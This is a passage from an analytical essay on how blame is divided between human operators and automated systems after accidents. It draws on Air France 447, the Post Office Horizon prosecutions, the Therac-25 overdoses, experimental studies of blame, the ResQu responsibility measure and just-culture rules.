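Certification standards can also encourage people to treat a conflict as operator error. By Elish's account, the American standards count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the pilots stalled the aircraft while trying to control it, and all 228 people on board died. Even if the handover itself was the problem, those standards would not count it as a failure, which leaves the pilots as the only part of the system that could have failed. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced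 the ones on this aircraft.

Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they do not show how common the pattern is. Experiments can at least measure whether people tend to blame the human.

### Who gets the blame when both drivers err

Awad et al. (2020) asked Americans about invented crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The main driver steered, and the second driver was there to correct mistakes. Either could be a person or a machine. In a "bad intervention", the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing, so both had erred. Participants rated each driver's blame from 0 to 100, and in the first three of the five studies they also rated causal responsibility on the same scale.

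When only one driver erred, participants gave that driver most of the blame, whether person or machine. When a person and a machine both erred, participants blamed the person more in all five studies.

| Study | Participants in the analysis | What they read | Extra points of blame for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | A short description of an avoidable death | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | The same crashes as in study 1 | 17.5 |
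| 3 | 389 | A choice between killing one pedestrian and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | A mock newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | The same mock article | 2.6 |

The fifth study is the best guide to the American public, because its sample was nationally representative, while the others recruited from an online platform for paid tasks. It also found the smallest effect. The fourth and fifth studies used the same articles, so the drop from 10.7 to 2.6 points probably comes from who took part. The third study's result is fragile too, because an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), reported no significant effect in that study. The earlier analysis included ratings of the car's programmer, which the published one dropped.

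The average blame ratings in the 2018 version also show where the gap comes from. When the main driver was a person who failed to avoid the pedestrian, participants gave that person 78 points if the second driver was a machine and 74 if it was another person. They gave the machine in the second role 53 points, compared with 69 when the main driver was also a machine. So sharing control with a person mostly reduced the blame on the machine and hardly increased the blame on the person. This is better evidence of a danger that faults will go unrepaired than of unfairness to the person. Awad and Levine draw a similar conclusion and worry that juries will put too little pressure on manufacturers to improve their cars.

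Other experiments found the opposite bias. In a study led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University, described in the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, participants blamed the automation and its maker more for a crash the automation caused than they blamed a driver for a crash the driver caused. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers however difficult the situation. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, automated cars were judged more harshly in five of six scenarios, but the result reversed sharply in the sixth because a human driver could more easily have foreseen the accident.

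These results are compatible with Awad and Levine's if people judge a machine harshly when it fails alone and less harshly when it fails together with a person. But in the three studies in *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found no difference in blame between people and machines. Their participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, and the more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other.

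*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence of unfairness. Participants mainly blamed the driver even though they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. Together, the experiments suggest that the operator is most at risk of unfair blame when both the operator and the machine made a mistake, which is also when investigators most need to keep examining the machine. They do not show that people always blame the operator.

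### The Post Office and Horizon

In Britain, the Post Office and the courts treated conflicts with a computer as the operator's fault for about fifteen years. Self-employed subpostmasters run most local post offices, and from about 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a system made by Fujitsu. Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should have. If the subpostmaster counted less, the Post Office treated the difference as the subpostmaster's debt, and often as evidence of a crime.

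When a Post Office branch has less cash than its accounting software, Horizon, says it should, there are at least three possible explanations: the money is missing, somebody has made a mistake, or the software has calculated the wrong total. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, the screen appeared to freeze while a subpostmaster was recording a delivery of £8,000. Each further press of the key recorded the delivery again, so Horizon showed four deliveries totalling £32,000, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

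The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, though other accounts give a similar figure for prosecutions. There had been 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, so the rate rose from about eight a year to more than fifty. The increase could have meant that the software was faulty or that a better accounting system was catching more thieves, and somebody should have tested Horizon to find out which before the next prosecution.

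English law made that test easy to avoid. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required anyone relying on a computer's output to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, a change the Post Office had wanted, according to the Law Gazette. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. As Computer Weekly points out, the Post Office therefore did not have to prove that Horizon was working when a shortfall appeared.

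If the defence can show that the software may have been faulty, the presumption no longer applies and the prosecution has to prove that it was not. But a defendant who doesn't have the system's records needs evidence of a fault to obtain them. In the Horizon cases, those records belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked for more information about Horizon's errors than the prosecution provided, and went to prison in 2010 while pregnant.

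Subpostmasters eventually won a group action in the High Court, which found in December 2019 that software errors could cause such shortfalls. The first convictions went back to the Court of Appeal in 2020, and in May 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed hundreds more.

The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". At least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result, and others lost their homes, savings and health. The volume deals mainly with these harms and compensation, and leaves detailed findings about responsibility to a later one.

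### Reforming the presumption

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (January 2025) asked for views on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. The ministry proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detector, and to leave out text messages, photographs, phone extraction reports and breathalyser readings. Excluding breathalysers is hard to justify in principle, because they calculate their results too. The practical reason is that courts deal with large numbers of driving offences, and fully examining the device in each case would be slow. The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby notes that the presumption speeds up litigation.

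According to DIGIT, the government also argued that the Horizon convictions resulted from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. This is only partly right. A dishonest prosecutor could still certify a faulty system as sound. But under the presumption, missing records damage the defence. If the prosecution first had to show that the system works, missing records would damage its own case instead.

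In the House of Lords, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to bring back section 69. The campaign group JUSTICE supported it in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), but Chakrabarti withdrew it on 11 February 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* quotes a government minister, Lord Stockwood, as saying that work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion". The Lords returned to the bill on 10 March, fourteen months after the call for evidence, and left the presumption in place. One peer called it an "absurdity" but was willing to wait, according to Parallel Parliament.

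### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three died of their injuries. Elish cites it as a case where operators escaped blame, because the manufacturer was already known to be at fault by the time the press took an interest. The earlier correspondence, which the computer scientists Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed in 1993, shows the harm in assuming from the start that the machine is sound.

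In June 1985, a patient in Marietta, Georgia, felt intense heat during treatment and told the technician that the machine had burned her. The technician said this was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), whether the machine could deliver its beam without spreading it out, and the company's engineers said it could not.

Seven weeks later in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped and displayed a message that it had given no dose. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators often did after such stops, and the same thing happened several times. But the patient had received a large overdose. AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch, changed the design and announced an enormous improvement in safety.

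After a third injury, in Yakima, Washington, the hospital wrote to AECL. The company replied in February 1986 that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the damage. It did not blame the operators, but ruling out the machine was enough to end the search for a cause.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, corrected a typing mistake on the screen, started the treatment and saw the message "Malfunction 54". The patient felt something like an electric shock. Engineers tested the machine and found nothing wrong, so the hospital put it back into use. Within days, the same operator saw the message again, and the machine fatally injured another patient. The operator and the hospital's physicist then worked through the sequence until they could reproduce the error. It appeared only when someone edited the prescription very quickly, as an experienced operator would. The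 engineers had tested the same commands, but not at that speed.

In the ten months or so after the physicist's question in Georgia, four more patients received overdoses. A sixth patient received one in January 1987, again in Yakima, because of a different software error. The company's engineers might not have found the timing error in 1985 even if they had believed the hospitals. But they could have told every hospital about the reports and stopped telling them that an overdose was impossible.

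### Operators who stop overriding

If an organisation treats every conflict as the operator's error, operators can stay out of trouble by following the system's recommendations, even wrong ones. Rejecting a recommendation creates a dispute to investigate and a record with the operator's name on it.

Suppose that for a particular decision, wrongly overriding the system and wrongly following it would do equal harm to the patient. The nurse should then override whenever the system is more likely wrong than right. But suppose the hospital's reaction to a wrong override is nine times as bad for the nurse as its reaction to wrongly following the system. If *p* is the chance that the system is wrong, overriding is safer for the nurse only when

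*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 9

which means that *p* must be above 90 per cent. A nurse who is 80 per cent sure that the system is wrong will do better to follow it.

It is unclear whether real operators reason like this. Awad and Levine speculate that drivers might learn not to correct a machine's mistake so that the machine is blamed for a crash. They also mention a suspicion that some judges rely on risk scores to reduce their own responsibility if a released defendant commits a crime. Neither claim is based on measurements. Poly and colleagues' review found high override rates for prescription alerts, which hardly suggests fear of overriding, but dismissing one of those alerts is routine and usually goes unnoticed. Fear of blame is more likely to discourage overrides where they are rare and visible, as when a call worker needs a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label.

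### The loss of an independent check

If operators stop overriding the system, the organisation still pays for their judgement but no longer gets it. Suppose a program makes 10,000 recommendations a year and 200 are wrong. Operators who judge for themselves catch 120 of the wrong ones and mistakenly reject 60 good ones, while operators who have learned to avoid conflict catch 20 and mistakenly reject 10.

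| | Independent operators | Operators who avoid conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Program's errors that get through | 80 | 180 |
| Errors that the operators add | 60 | 10 |
| Total wrong decisions | 140 | 190 |
| Chance that a recommendation is wrong when the operator agrees | 0.8% | 1.8% |

Without an operator, a recommendation has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. If an independent operator agrees with it, that chance falls below 1 per cent, but a manager learns almost nothing when an operator who avoids conflict agrees.

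The comparison depends on how good the operators are. If the independent group wrongly rejected 150 good recommendations, total errors would rise to 230, and the organisation would do better without their overrides. Before deciding how much overriding to encourage, the organisation needs to count both the bad recommendations operators accept and the good ones they reject.

Overrides also help people find faults. At Partners HealthCare, clinicians' irritated comments when overriding the system helped to do this. An organisation that punishes overrides loses this early warning of faults, as well as a second opinion on the system's decisions.

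Operators lose skills when automation takes over a task. Elish cites this as part of the explanation for the Air France 447 crash, since the two junior pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses. Automation causes this loss even when no one is blamed, but operators who avoid overriding the system for fear of blame get even less practice, and may be worse at it when they have to.

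### The case for blaming the operator

Operators do err, often by overriding a machine that is right. A local journalist later argued that the plant at Three Mile Island might have recovered on its own if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. Poly and colleagues' review linked inappropriate overrides to harm from drugs. Some wrong overrides are predictable, because people lose trust in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing each make the same mistake, according to research by Berkeley Dietvorst and others that Awad and colleagues cite.

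Holding one person responsible also has practical advantages. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation, so everyone in the cockpit knows who must act. A machine cannot feel responsible or ashamed of carelessness. If operators expect an investigator to excuse them, some will take less care, and a few may blame the machine for their own mistakes.

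Statistics that blame most accidents on operators partly reflect the practice of treating conflicts as operator error by default, so they can't justify that practice on their own. Suppose that of 100 conflicts, 40 are system faults, 40 are operator errors and 20 are genuine disagreements. If investigators can prove only half the system faults and record everything else as operator error, they will report 80 operator errors, twice the true number. The next investigator may then cite that 80 per cent as a reason not to look further.

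The argument that blame encourages care is better, but it supports accurate findings more than harsh ones, because blame gives operators a reason to be careful only if careful operators are less likely to be blamed. Suppose a hospital that assumes operator error after a bad outcome blames 90 per cent of careless nurses and 80 per cent of careful ones. Care then reduces a nurse's risk of blame by only 10 percentage points. If the hospital investigates instead, and blames 70 per cent of the careless and 10 per cent of the careful, care reduces the risk by 60 points, although the hospital blames fewer nurses overall.

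The supporters are right that a rule excusing nearly everyone gives nurses less reason to be careful. If the hospital blamed only 8 per cent of careless nurses and 2 per cent of careful ones, being careful would reduce a nurse's risk of blame by 6 percentage points, less than under the default. A just culture therefore depends on investigators who can tell honest mistakes from recklessness.

### When the two mistakes cost the same

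Wrongly blaming an operator often does more harm than wrongly blaming the system, because it leaves a fault in every copy of the system, whereas the opposite mistake usually leaves only one operator without retraining.

Suppose a hospital group owns 2,000 pumps of one model and has to act before the evidence is complete. For simplicity, either the nurse erred or the pumps have a fault. If the group wrongly blames the nurse, the fault will harm four more patients before somebody finds it. If it wrongly blames the pumps, the nurse will repeat the mistake and harm one. Let *q* be the probability that the nurse erred:

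expected harm from blaming the nurse = (1 − *q*) × 4

expected harm from blaming the pumps = *q* × 1

Blaming the nurse does less harm than treating the pumps as faulty only when *q* is above 4/(4 + 1), or 80 per cent. At 70 per cent, the nurse probably erred, but blaming the nurse would harm 1.2 patients on average, while treating the pumps as faulty would harm 0.7.

| Situation | Patients harmed by wrongly blaming the nurse | Patients harmed by wrongly blaming the pumps | Blame the nurse when *q* is above |
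|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Other hospitals would soon find the fault anyway | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The whole ward learned the same mistake in training | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Withdrawing sound pumps would harm three other patients | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Others would soon find the fault, and withdrawing sound pumps would harm three patients | 1 | 4 | 20% |

Wrongly blaming the operator does as much harm as wrongly blaming the system when the system's fault would not spread or last, when the operator's mistake is as widespread as a software bug, or when people depend on the system that an investigator wants to withdraw. The last case matters for automation that prevents more harm than it causes. Elish criticizes how people blame pilots but accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall.

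The table includes only harm to patients. Including the harm to an innocent nurse would raise the threshold in every row. A criminal court rightly sets a much higher threshold because it may send the defendant to prison. The Horizon prosecutions reversed the burden of proof by presuming that the system was sound and leaving the defendant to prove otherwise.

Most of the harm in the first column comes from closing the investigation too early. A hospital can act before it settles on one explanation. The group could check the nurse's technique, warn its other wards and keep testing the pump in the same week.

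## Working out what the operator could have done

It is fair to hold operators to account only for problems they knew about or could have discovered, and had the time and power to correct. So before a hospital decides whether to discipline the nurse who silenced the pump, somebody has to reconstruct what the nurse could have done at ten past three. If managers settle on blame first, the reconstruction easily turns into a list of everything the nurse missed.

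The investigator should ask, in this order, what the operator could see, how long there was to act, whether an override existed and worked, what instructions the operator had from training and policy, and what consequences the operator would have faced for departing from the system. This order saves work because an early answer can make later questions less important. For example, if nothing available to the nurse showed that the line was blocked, the quality of the pump's controls hardly matters.

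### What the operator could see, and for how long

An operator may have no reason to look for information that is available. A nurse could find a closed clamp under a blanket by lifting the blanket, so the investigator also has to ask whether anything gave the nurse a reason to lift it. An alarm that has been right all week gives a stronger reason than one that follows thirteen false alarms in the same night.

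The operator's response time should be counted from when they could first have known of the problem, which is often later than when it began. Suppose the clamp closed at 2.50, the pump's alarm sounded at 3.10 and the patient was in danger by 3.25. The blockage took 35 minutes to become dangerous, but the nurse had only 15 minutes to respond, minus any time other patients needed.

Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, give rough figures for how long people take to make sense of a surprise. One alarm guideline for process plants assumes that an operator can handle six high-priority alarms an hour, or one every ten minutes. The pilots who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, after birds had knocked out its engines, took about two minutes to decide, which Johnsen and Park consider an exceptional minimum. They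 advise against blaming operators, especially those who had less than three to ten minutes to understand a new situation.

That is too loose to serve as a cut-off, because the figures come from a guideline and a few cases, and some jobs depend on rehearsed responses that take seconds. A pilot who has practised abandoning a take-off does not need three minutes to recognise a failed engine. It matters more whether the operator had met the situation before, even in training. The Lion Air pilots had not, since their manuals did not mention MCAS.

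### Overrides, instructions and the price of refusing

An override may exist and still be useless. The investigator has to check whether the operator could reach it, whether it worked against this fault, and whether the operator could tell when to use it. The Lion Air crew had switches to cut off the electric trim, but the symptoms did not match the checklist for using those switches.

An operator can lack authority as well as equipment. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes a "double bind" in which an organisation gives somebody a role without enough authority to carry it out. The call workers in Allegheny County were partly in this position, because they needed a supervisor's agreement to reject a mandatory label.

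The investigator should next review the training records and written policy, and check whether anyone could have followed the policy. Suppose a hospital tells its nurses to inspect the line at every pump alarm. Each inspection takes three minutes, and one nurse's pumps sound 25 times an hour, so obeying the policy would take 75 minutes of every hour. The nurse broke the policy, but anyone else on that shift would have too, because the hospital's own rota made it impossible to follow.

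The last question is what consequences the operator would have faced for refusing. IFATCA's *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), a working paper from the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, describes a hypothetical controller who rejects a system's optional advice as wrong, after which two aircraft come too close together. The federation predicts that the controller will "most certainly bear the liability". It represents controllers and cites no case, so this is weak evidence of how courts would rule, but even a mistaken fear of blame can discourage an override. A wrong decision is still wrong if the operator would have faced a heavy penalty for refusing, but the people who set that penalty are part of the explanation.

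### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" became prominent in debates about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that a person might be nominally in charge of a weapon but unable to influence what it did. Johnsen and Park apply the phrase to safety, defining it as people's ability to control a whole system, including its technology and organisation, well enough to avoid accidents, given human abilities and limits.

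The test of meaningful control combines the five questions about the operator's position. An operator who could not see the problem, had no time to respond or had no working override did not have meaningful control over that event, regardless of the job description. Training and the consequences of refusing more often affect how much control the operator had.

IFATCA's policy is that a controller's responsibility should shrink as the level of automation rises and the controller's ability to intervene falls. Tying responsibility to the ability to intervene is sound. The level of automation is a poor guide by itself, because someone watching a highly automated plant with a clear display and a reliable stop button may have more control than someone operating a crude machine that has neither.

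### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer wanted a number for how much the person contributes. Their ResQu measure uses entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. For a variable X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Let Z be the action that is finally carried out. The automation contributes its readings Y₁ … Yₘ, its analysis Yₐ and its chosen action Yₛ. The person's share is then

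Resp(Z) = H(Z / Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

The slash inside the brackets means "given". The top line is the uncertainty about the action that remains for somebody who already knows everything the automation measured, concluded and chose. In the model, only the person can account for that remainder. When a system produces a single classification Y and the person makes the final choice X, the formula reduces to

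Resp(Z) = H(X / Y) / H(X)

Suppose a program recommends admitting half of a hospital's emergency patients and sending the other half home, and a doctor decides. If the doctor always complies, the recommendation settles every decision, H(X / Y) is 0, and so is the doctor's share. Now suppose the doctor departs from the recommendation at random in 10 per cent of cases. The doctor still admits half the patients, so H(X) is 1 bit, and

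H(X / Y) = −0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469

The share is about 0.47.

| How often the doctor departs at random | Doctor's share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% of cases | 0.08 |
| 10% of cases | 0.47 |
| 50% of cases | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

The formula measures how well the recommendation predicts the doctor's decision. In the last row, the doctor reverses every recommendation, so the recommendation predicts each decision perfectly. The result looks absurd because this doctor has changed every patient's treatment.

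The share also does not depend on whether the departures were wise. Suppose the program is right 90 per cent of the time for each kind of recommendation. A doctor who departs from it in exactly the 10 per cent of cases where the program is wrong is right every time. A doctor who departs at random in 10 per cent of cases is right only 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Both score 0.47, because the measure tracks contribution, so an investigator cannot use it to judge competence or guilt.

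A share of 0 is just as ambiguous. The doctor may have had no power to refuse, may have sensibly trusted an excellent program, or may have approved everything without reading it. Douer and Meyer treat some causal responsibility as a requirement for meaningful control, which makes sense when they use the measure to compare designs. After an accident, this requirement could mislead, because a careless operator with a working override would look the same as a powerless one.

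It helps to compare the operator's actual share with a rational operator's. In Douer and Meyer's worked model of a weapon system, a rational operator's share falls below 20 per cent once the automation is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, provided that both put the same value on each outcome. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with a system's help. The model's predictions correlated strongly with the shares that participants actually had and with the responsibility they felt, except when people who were poor at the task had a much better system and relied on it too little. A doctor whose share is 0 where a rational colleague's would be 0.4 may be relying on the system too much. Showing that takes many decisions made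 under stable conditions, and the model ignores how much time the operator had.

### The cheese factory

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure to an Israeli dairy. The dairy stores milk in 30 containers, each with a sensor that alerts the control room when the milk runs out. The operator then presses a button that flushes the container with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and reports a full container as empty. If the operator presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk, and a few minutes later green product appears on the production line.

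Each container produces 4.8 genuine alerts a day and very few false ones, so about 99.975 per cent of alerts are correct. Operators estimated they could judge a container's state from memory with 90 per cent accuracy. An operator who thinks a container is still full can leave the control room, climb a ladder and look inside, which delays production by 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels if the alert was right. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average.

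Even when the operator doubts the alert, the chance that it is false is only about 0.2 per cent. The expected cost is then about 11 shekels for flushing and about 748 for checking, so a rational operator should always press the button. The alert fully determines the action, so H(X / Y) is 0 and the operator's share is zero.

Douer and colleagues then gave five people at the dairy a questionnaire about a fictional accident. In the story, the operator obeys a false alert on a busy morning, and 10,000 shekels' worth of milk is lost. The shift supervisor in the story has filled that container half an hour earlier but is out of the room. The dairy's control-room operator thought the fictional operator had little responsibility. The dairy's shift supervisor considered the fictional operator fully responsible for not calling to ask, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker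 gave similar ratings.

When the loss was 2,000 shekels, the supervisor and the two managers held the operator only partly responsible. The result may not be the only reason, because this second story also made the alert more plausible, as the container had been filled hours before. In a third story the operator doubted an alert, went to check and found that it was correct. Three of the five people still held the operator responsible for the delay. Douer and colleagues rightly call these answers anecdotal, since only five people gave them, but they show that people can blame an operator both for obeying an alert and for questioning it.

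The calculation considers only flushing or climbing the ladder, so it doesn't address the supervisor's point about calling. A call that settled the matter would be worth up to about 11 shekels in lost time if the operator had doubts, and 0.14 shekels otherwise. The first story mentions no doubts, so the operator acted reasonably. A screen showing when somebody last filled each container would have given the operator grounds for doubt, and the designers are responsible for its absence.

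### Judging a decision without its outcome

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after an event, to see it as more predictable than it was. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its risk systems, and the chief executive and two senior managers resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people should always have to resign in such cases. The answer depends partly on how many similar warnings were false alarms, which people easily forget when the news covers only the one that wasn't.

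The ResQu share cannot help with a single event, because one decision does not reveal the probabilities behind it. Douer and Meyer therefore propose a second measure, "reasonability", which compares the action that the operator chose with the best action available on the same information:

Rsnble(chosen action) = e^(expected value of chosen action) / e^(expected value of best action)

In their example, 20 per cent of cases are real threats. The system flags 69 per cent of the threats and 7 per cent of the harmless cases, and it has flagged this one. On that evidence alone, the chance of a threat is 72 per cent. But the operator has independent evidence that points strongly the other way and by itself would put the chance at 1 per cent. Combining the two gives 8 per cent. A correct decision of either kind is worth 10 points, a false alarm costs 10 and a missed threat costs 20:

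expected value of accepting the warning = 0.08 × 10 − 0.92 × 10 = −8.4

expected value of rejecting it = −0.08 × 20 + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6

The operator rejects the warning, and the threat turns out to be real. The decision still scores 1, the maximum, because it was the better choice given what the operator knew. Accepting the warning would have scored almost 0, even though it would have turned out well.

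The intermediate scores are less trustworthy because they depend on the unit used for the values. In another of Douer and Meyer's examples, two actions are nearly equal and the slightly worse one scores 78 per cent. Multiplying every value by ten, as when changing from centimetres to millimetres, would lower that score to 9 per cent. An investigator can use the method to work out which action was better, but should not offer a court the percentage.

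Most investigators lack such neat probabilities. They can still limit hindsight by writing down what the operator knew, minute by minute, before adding anything learned later, and by checking the pump's log for similar alarms that nurses silenced without harm.

### Would a peer have done the same?

The substitution test involves imagining a comparable colleague in the operator's place. *Consequences 7*, part of an online guide to just culture, credits it to a 1995 proposal by Johnston, a human factors specialist and airline training captain. Under a Vietnam Airlines guide, peers judge whether somebody equally motivated, competent and qualified could have made the same error in similar circumstances. If so, the person is probably blameless. If not, the airline looks for causes in the system, such as poor training, and considers negligence only if it finds none.

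Asking whether a good colleague could have made the same mistake is a loose test, because almost any mistake is possible on a bad day. *Consequences 7* uses a stricter test, which is how a peer would have been likely to act. If three out of ten competent nurses would have silenced the alarm and walked on, a nurse who did so passes the looser test but fails the stricter one. The stricter test matches the test for operator error. The looser one is better for deciding on punishment, because it is hard to call something reckless when three in ten good nurses would do it.

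Colleagues asked what they would have done already know about the clamp, and few will admit that they would have missed it. A simulator gives better evidence if the participants do not know what is coming. Even then, small groups prove little. If none of ten nurses makes the mistake, the true rate among nurses could still be as high as 26 per cent. For a new system with few users, there may be no real peers to ask.

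The test also fails when the peers share a bad habit. Suppose 18 of the 20 nurses on one ward silence pump alarms without checking the line, but only 4 of 20 do on similar wards elsewhere. A panel from the nurse's own ward would find nothing unusual, while an outside panel would find an error. The investigator should then ask how the habit spread and why managers tolerated it. The nurse may not deserve punishment for learning the job as the ward taught it, but the practice still falls short of professional standards of care.

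Before the substitution test, the Vietnam Airlines guide applies a foresight test, which it attributes to the psychologist James Reason. The test is whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as raising the risk. It can catch some shared habits. If everyone on the ward turns the alarm volume down for a quiet night, knowing this is dangerous, they pass the substitution test but fail the foresight test.

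Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also worked as an airline pilot, observes that the supervisors, police officers and judges who assess an operator are rarely "juries of peers" and often do not know the messy details of the work. A good panel needs people who learned the same job somewhere other than the operator's workplace.

### Just culture

Just culture is a policy on punishment based on these judgements. Article 2 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which covers the reporting of safety incidents, gives the legal definition for European aviation. In a just culture, front-line operators or others are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions that are "commensurate with their experience and training", but "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated".

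This leaves a gap, because an operator can be careless by the standard of their own training without being grossly negligent. Article 16 helps fill it by describing the conduct that loses protection. According to the reference page *European Union Regulations*, that conduct is either wilful misconduct or a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure to take the care the situation evidently requires. Ordinary carelessness does not meet that standard. The regulation does not apply to hospitals, but the distinction works there too. A nurse who glances at the tubing and misses a clamp has made a mistake, while one who silences the alarm as the patient visibly collapses has disregarded an obvious risk.

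So just culture is not free of blame, although people in aviation still have to explain this. ICAO/IFATCA's *Just Culture* (2026), a workshop presentation, asked participants whether just culture is blame-free, and what it is for if accident investigations do not apportion blame. One answer is that employers and prosecutors do blame people, and staff who fear them may stop reporting mistakes.

Software that learns from data makes the standard "commensurate with their experience and training" harder to apply. In *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Baumgartner and Malakis, both air traffic controllers, point out that controllers receive no formal training in such systems or their limitations, so almost any response to a strange suggestion from one might count as commensurate with their training. They conclude that responsibility shifts towards the organisation and that the industry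 should consider redefining just culture. IFATCA's 2025 paper also says that terms such as "honest error" and "gross negligence" need new definitions.

The lawyer Federico Franchina proposes a different remedy in *Artificial Intelligence and the Just Culture Principle* (2023), which is to keep the principle as it is but take account of the machine's part in the decision. Franchina considers a controller who ignores correct advice and one who follows wrong advice. In both cases, the investigator has to ask what standard the advice was based on and whether the controller had any duty to follow it. Franchina thinks it would be unfair to hold people solely responsible merely because their job is to oversee the machine.

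Franchina has the stronger argument, because the existing definition can handle most such cases. A controller needs only ordinary training, not knowledge of neural networks, to see that a system has just assigned two converging aircraft the same height, so following that advice is an error. But if the advice was wrong only because the system performs badly in a rare wind pattern that nobody had mentioned, following it was commensurate with the controller's training, and the lack of training in AI excuses the mistake.

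Even a clear definition has limited force outside the organisation that adopts it. An airline's promise not to punish an honest mistake does not bind prosecutors. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, brought judges and prosecutors together with aviation professionals in Ljubljana in September 2025 to discuss automation and justice. Its *Human Factors Newsletter* (2025) reports that law and regulation are struggling to keep up with the technology, and that courts often have little freedom in how they apply existing law.

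## Who answers when the system was at fault

Several organisations are usually involved in making and running a system, so finding the system at fault does not settle who is responsible. Suppose investigators on the night ward conclude that the pump malfunctioned because it should have repeated its alarm after two minutes and did not. The manufacturer wrote the software, a supplier made the pressure sensor, the hospital bought the pump and chose its settings, a contractor serviced it, and the nurse used it. Each one's responsibility depends on the kind of fault.

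| Party | Malfunction | Design failure | Coordination breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The harm, and repairs to every other copy | The harm, and a better specification | Displays and handovers that misled the operator |
| Supplier | Its own faulty part or data | The design of its part, unless the manufacturer dictated it | A part that reported its own state wrongly |
| Deployer | Keeping the system in use after warnings | Using it in conditions it was not made for | Poor training, or too few staff to check anything |
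| Maintainer | Bad repairs and skipped tests | Changes it made to the design | Changes it did not tell the operators about |
| Operator | Ignoring clear signs of a fault | Ignoring a limit that training had covered | Not checking who was in control, despite having reason and time |

The manufacturer has the widest duty because it can correct every copy and product liability law often makes it pay without proof that it was careless. The others are usually liable only for negligence. But an employer must generally pay for its employees' negligence at work, so the hospital may owe the family money for the nurse's mistake even if its managers did nothing wrong.

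One party's failure does not excuse another's. After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration revoked the certificate of the Florida company that had repaired the faulty vane, but Boeing still had to answer for software that relied on one vane at a time. If the hospital had set the pump's alarm threshold far below the recommended value, it would have to answer for the thirteen false alarms, and the manufacturer would still have to answer for the bug.

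### What the operator still owes

An operator can still have some duty when the system was at fault, because the operator is often the only person close enough to limit the harm. A nurse who saw a patient collapsing and did nothing would be at fault for not acting, even though the nurse did not write the faulty software.

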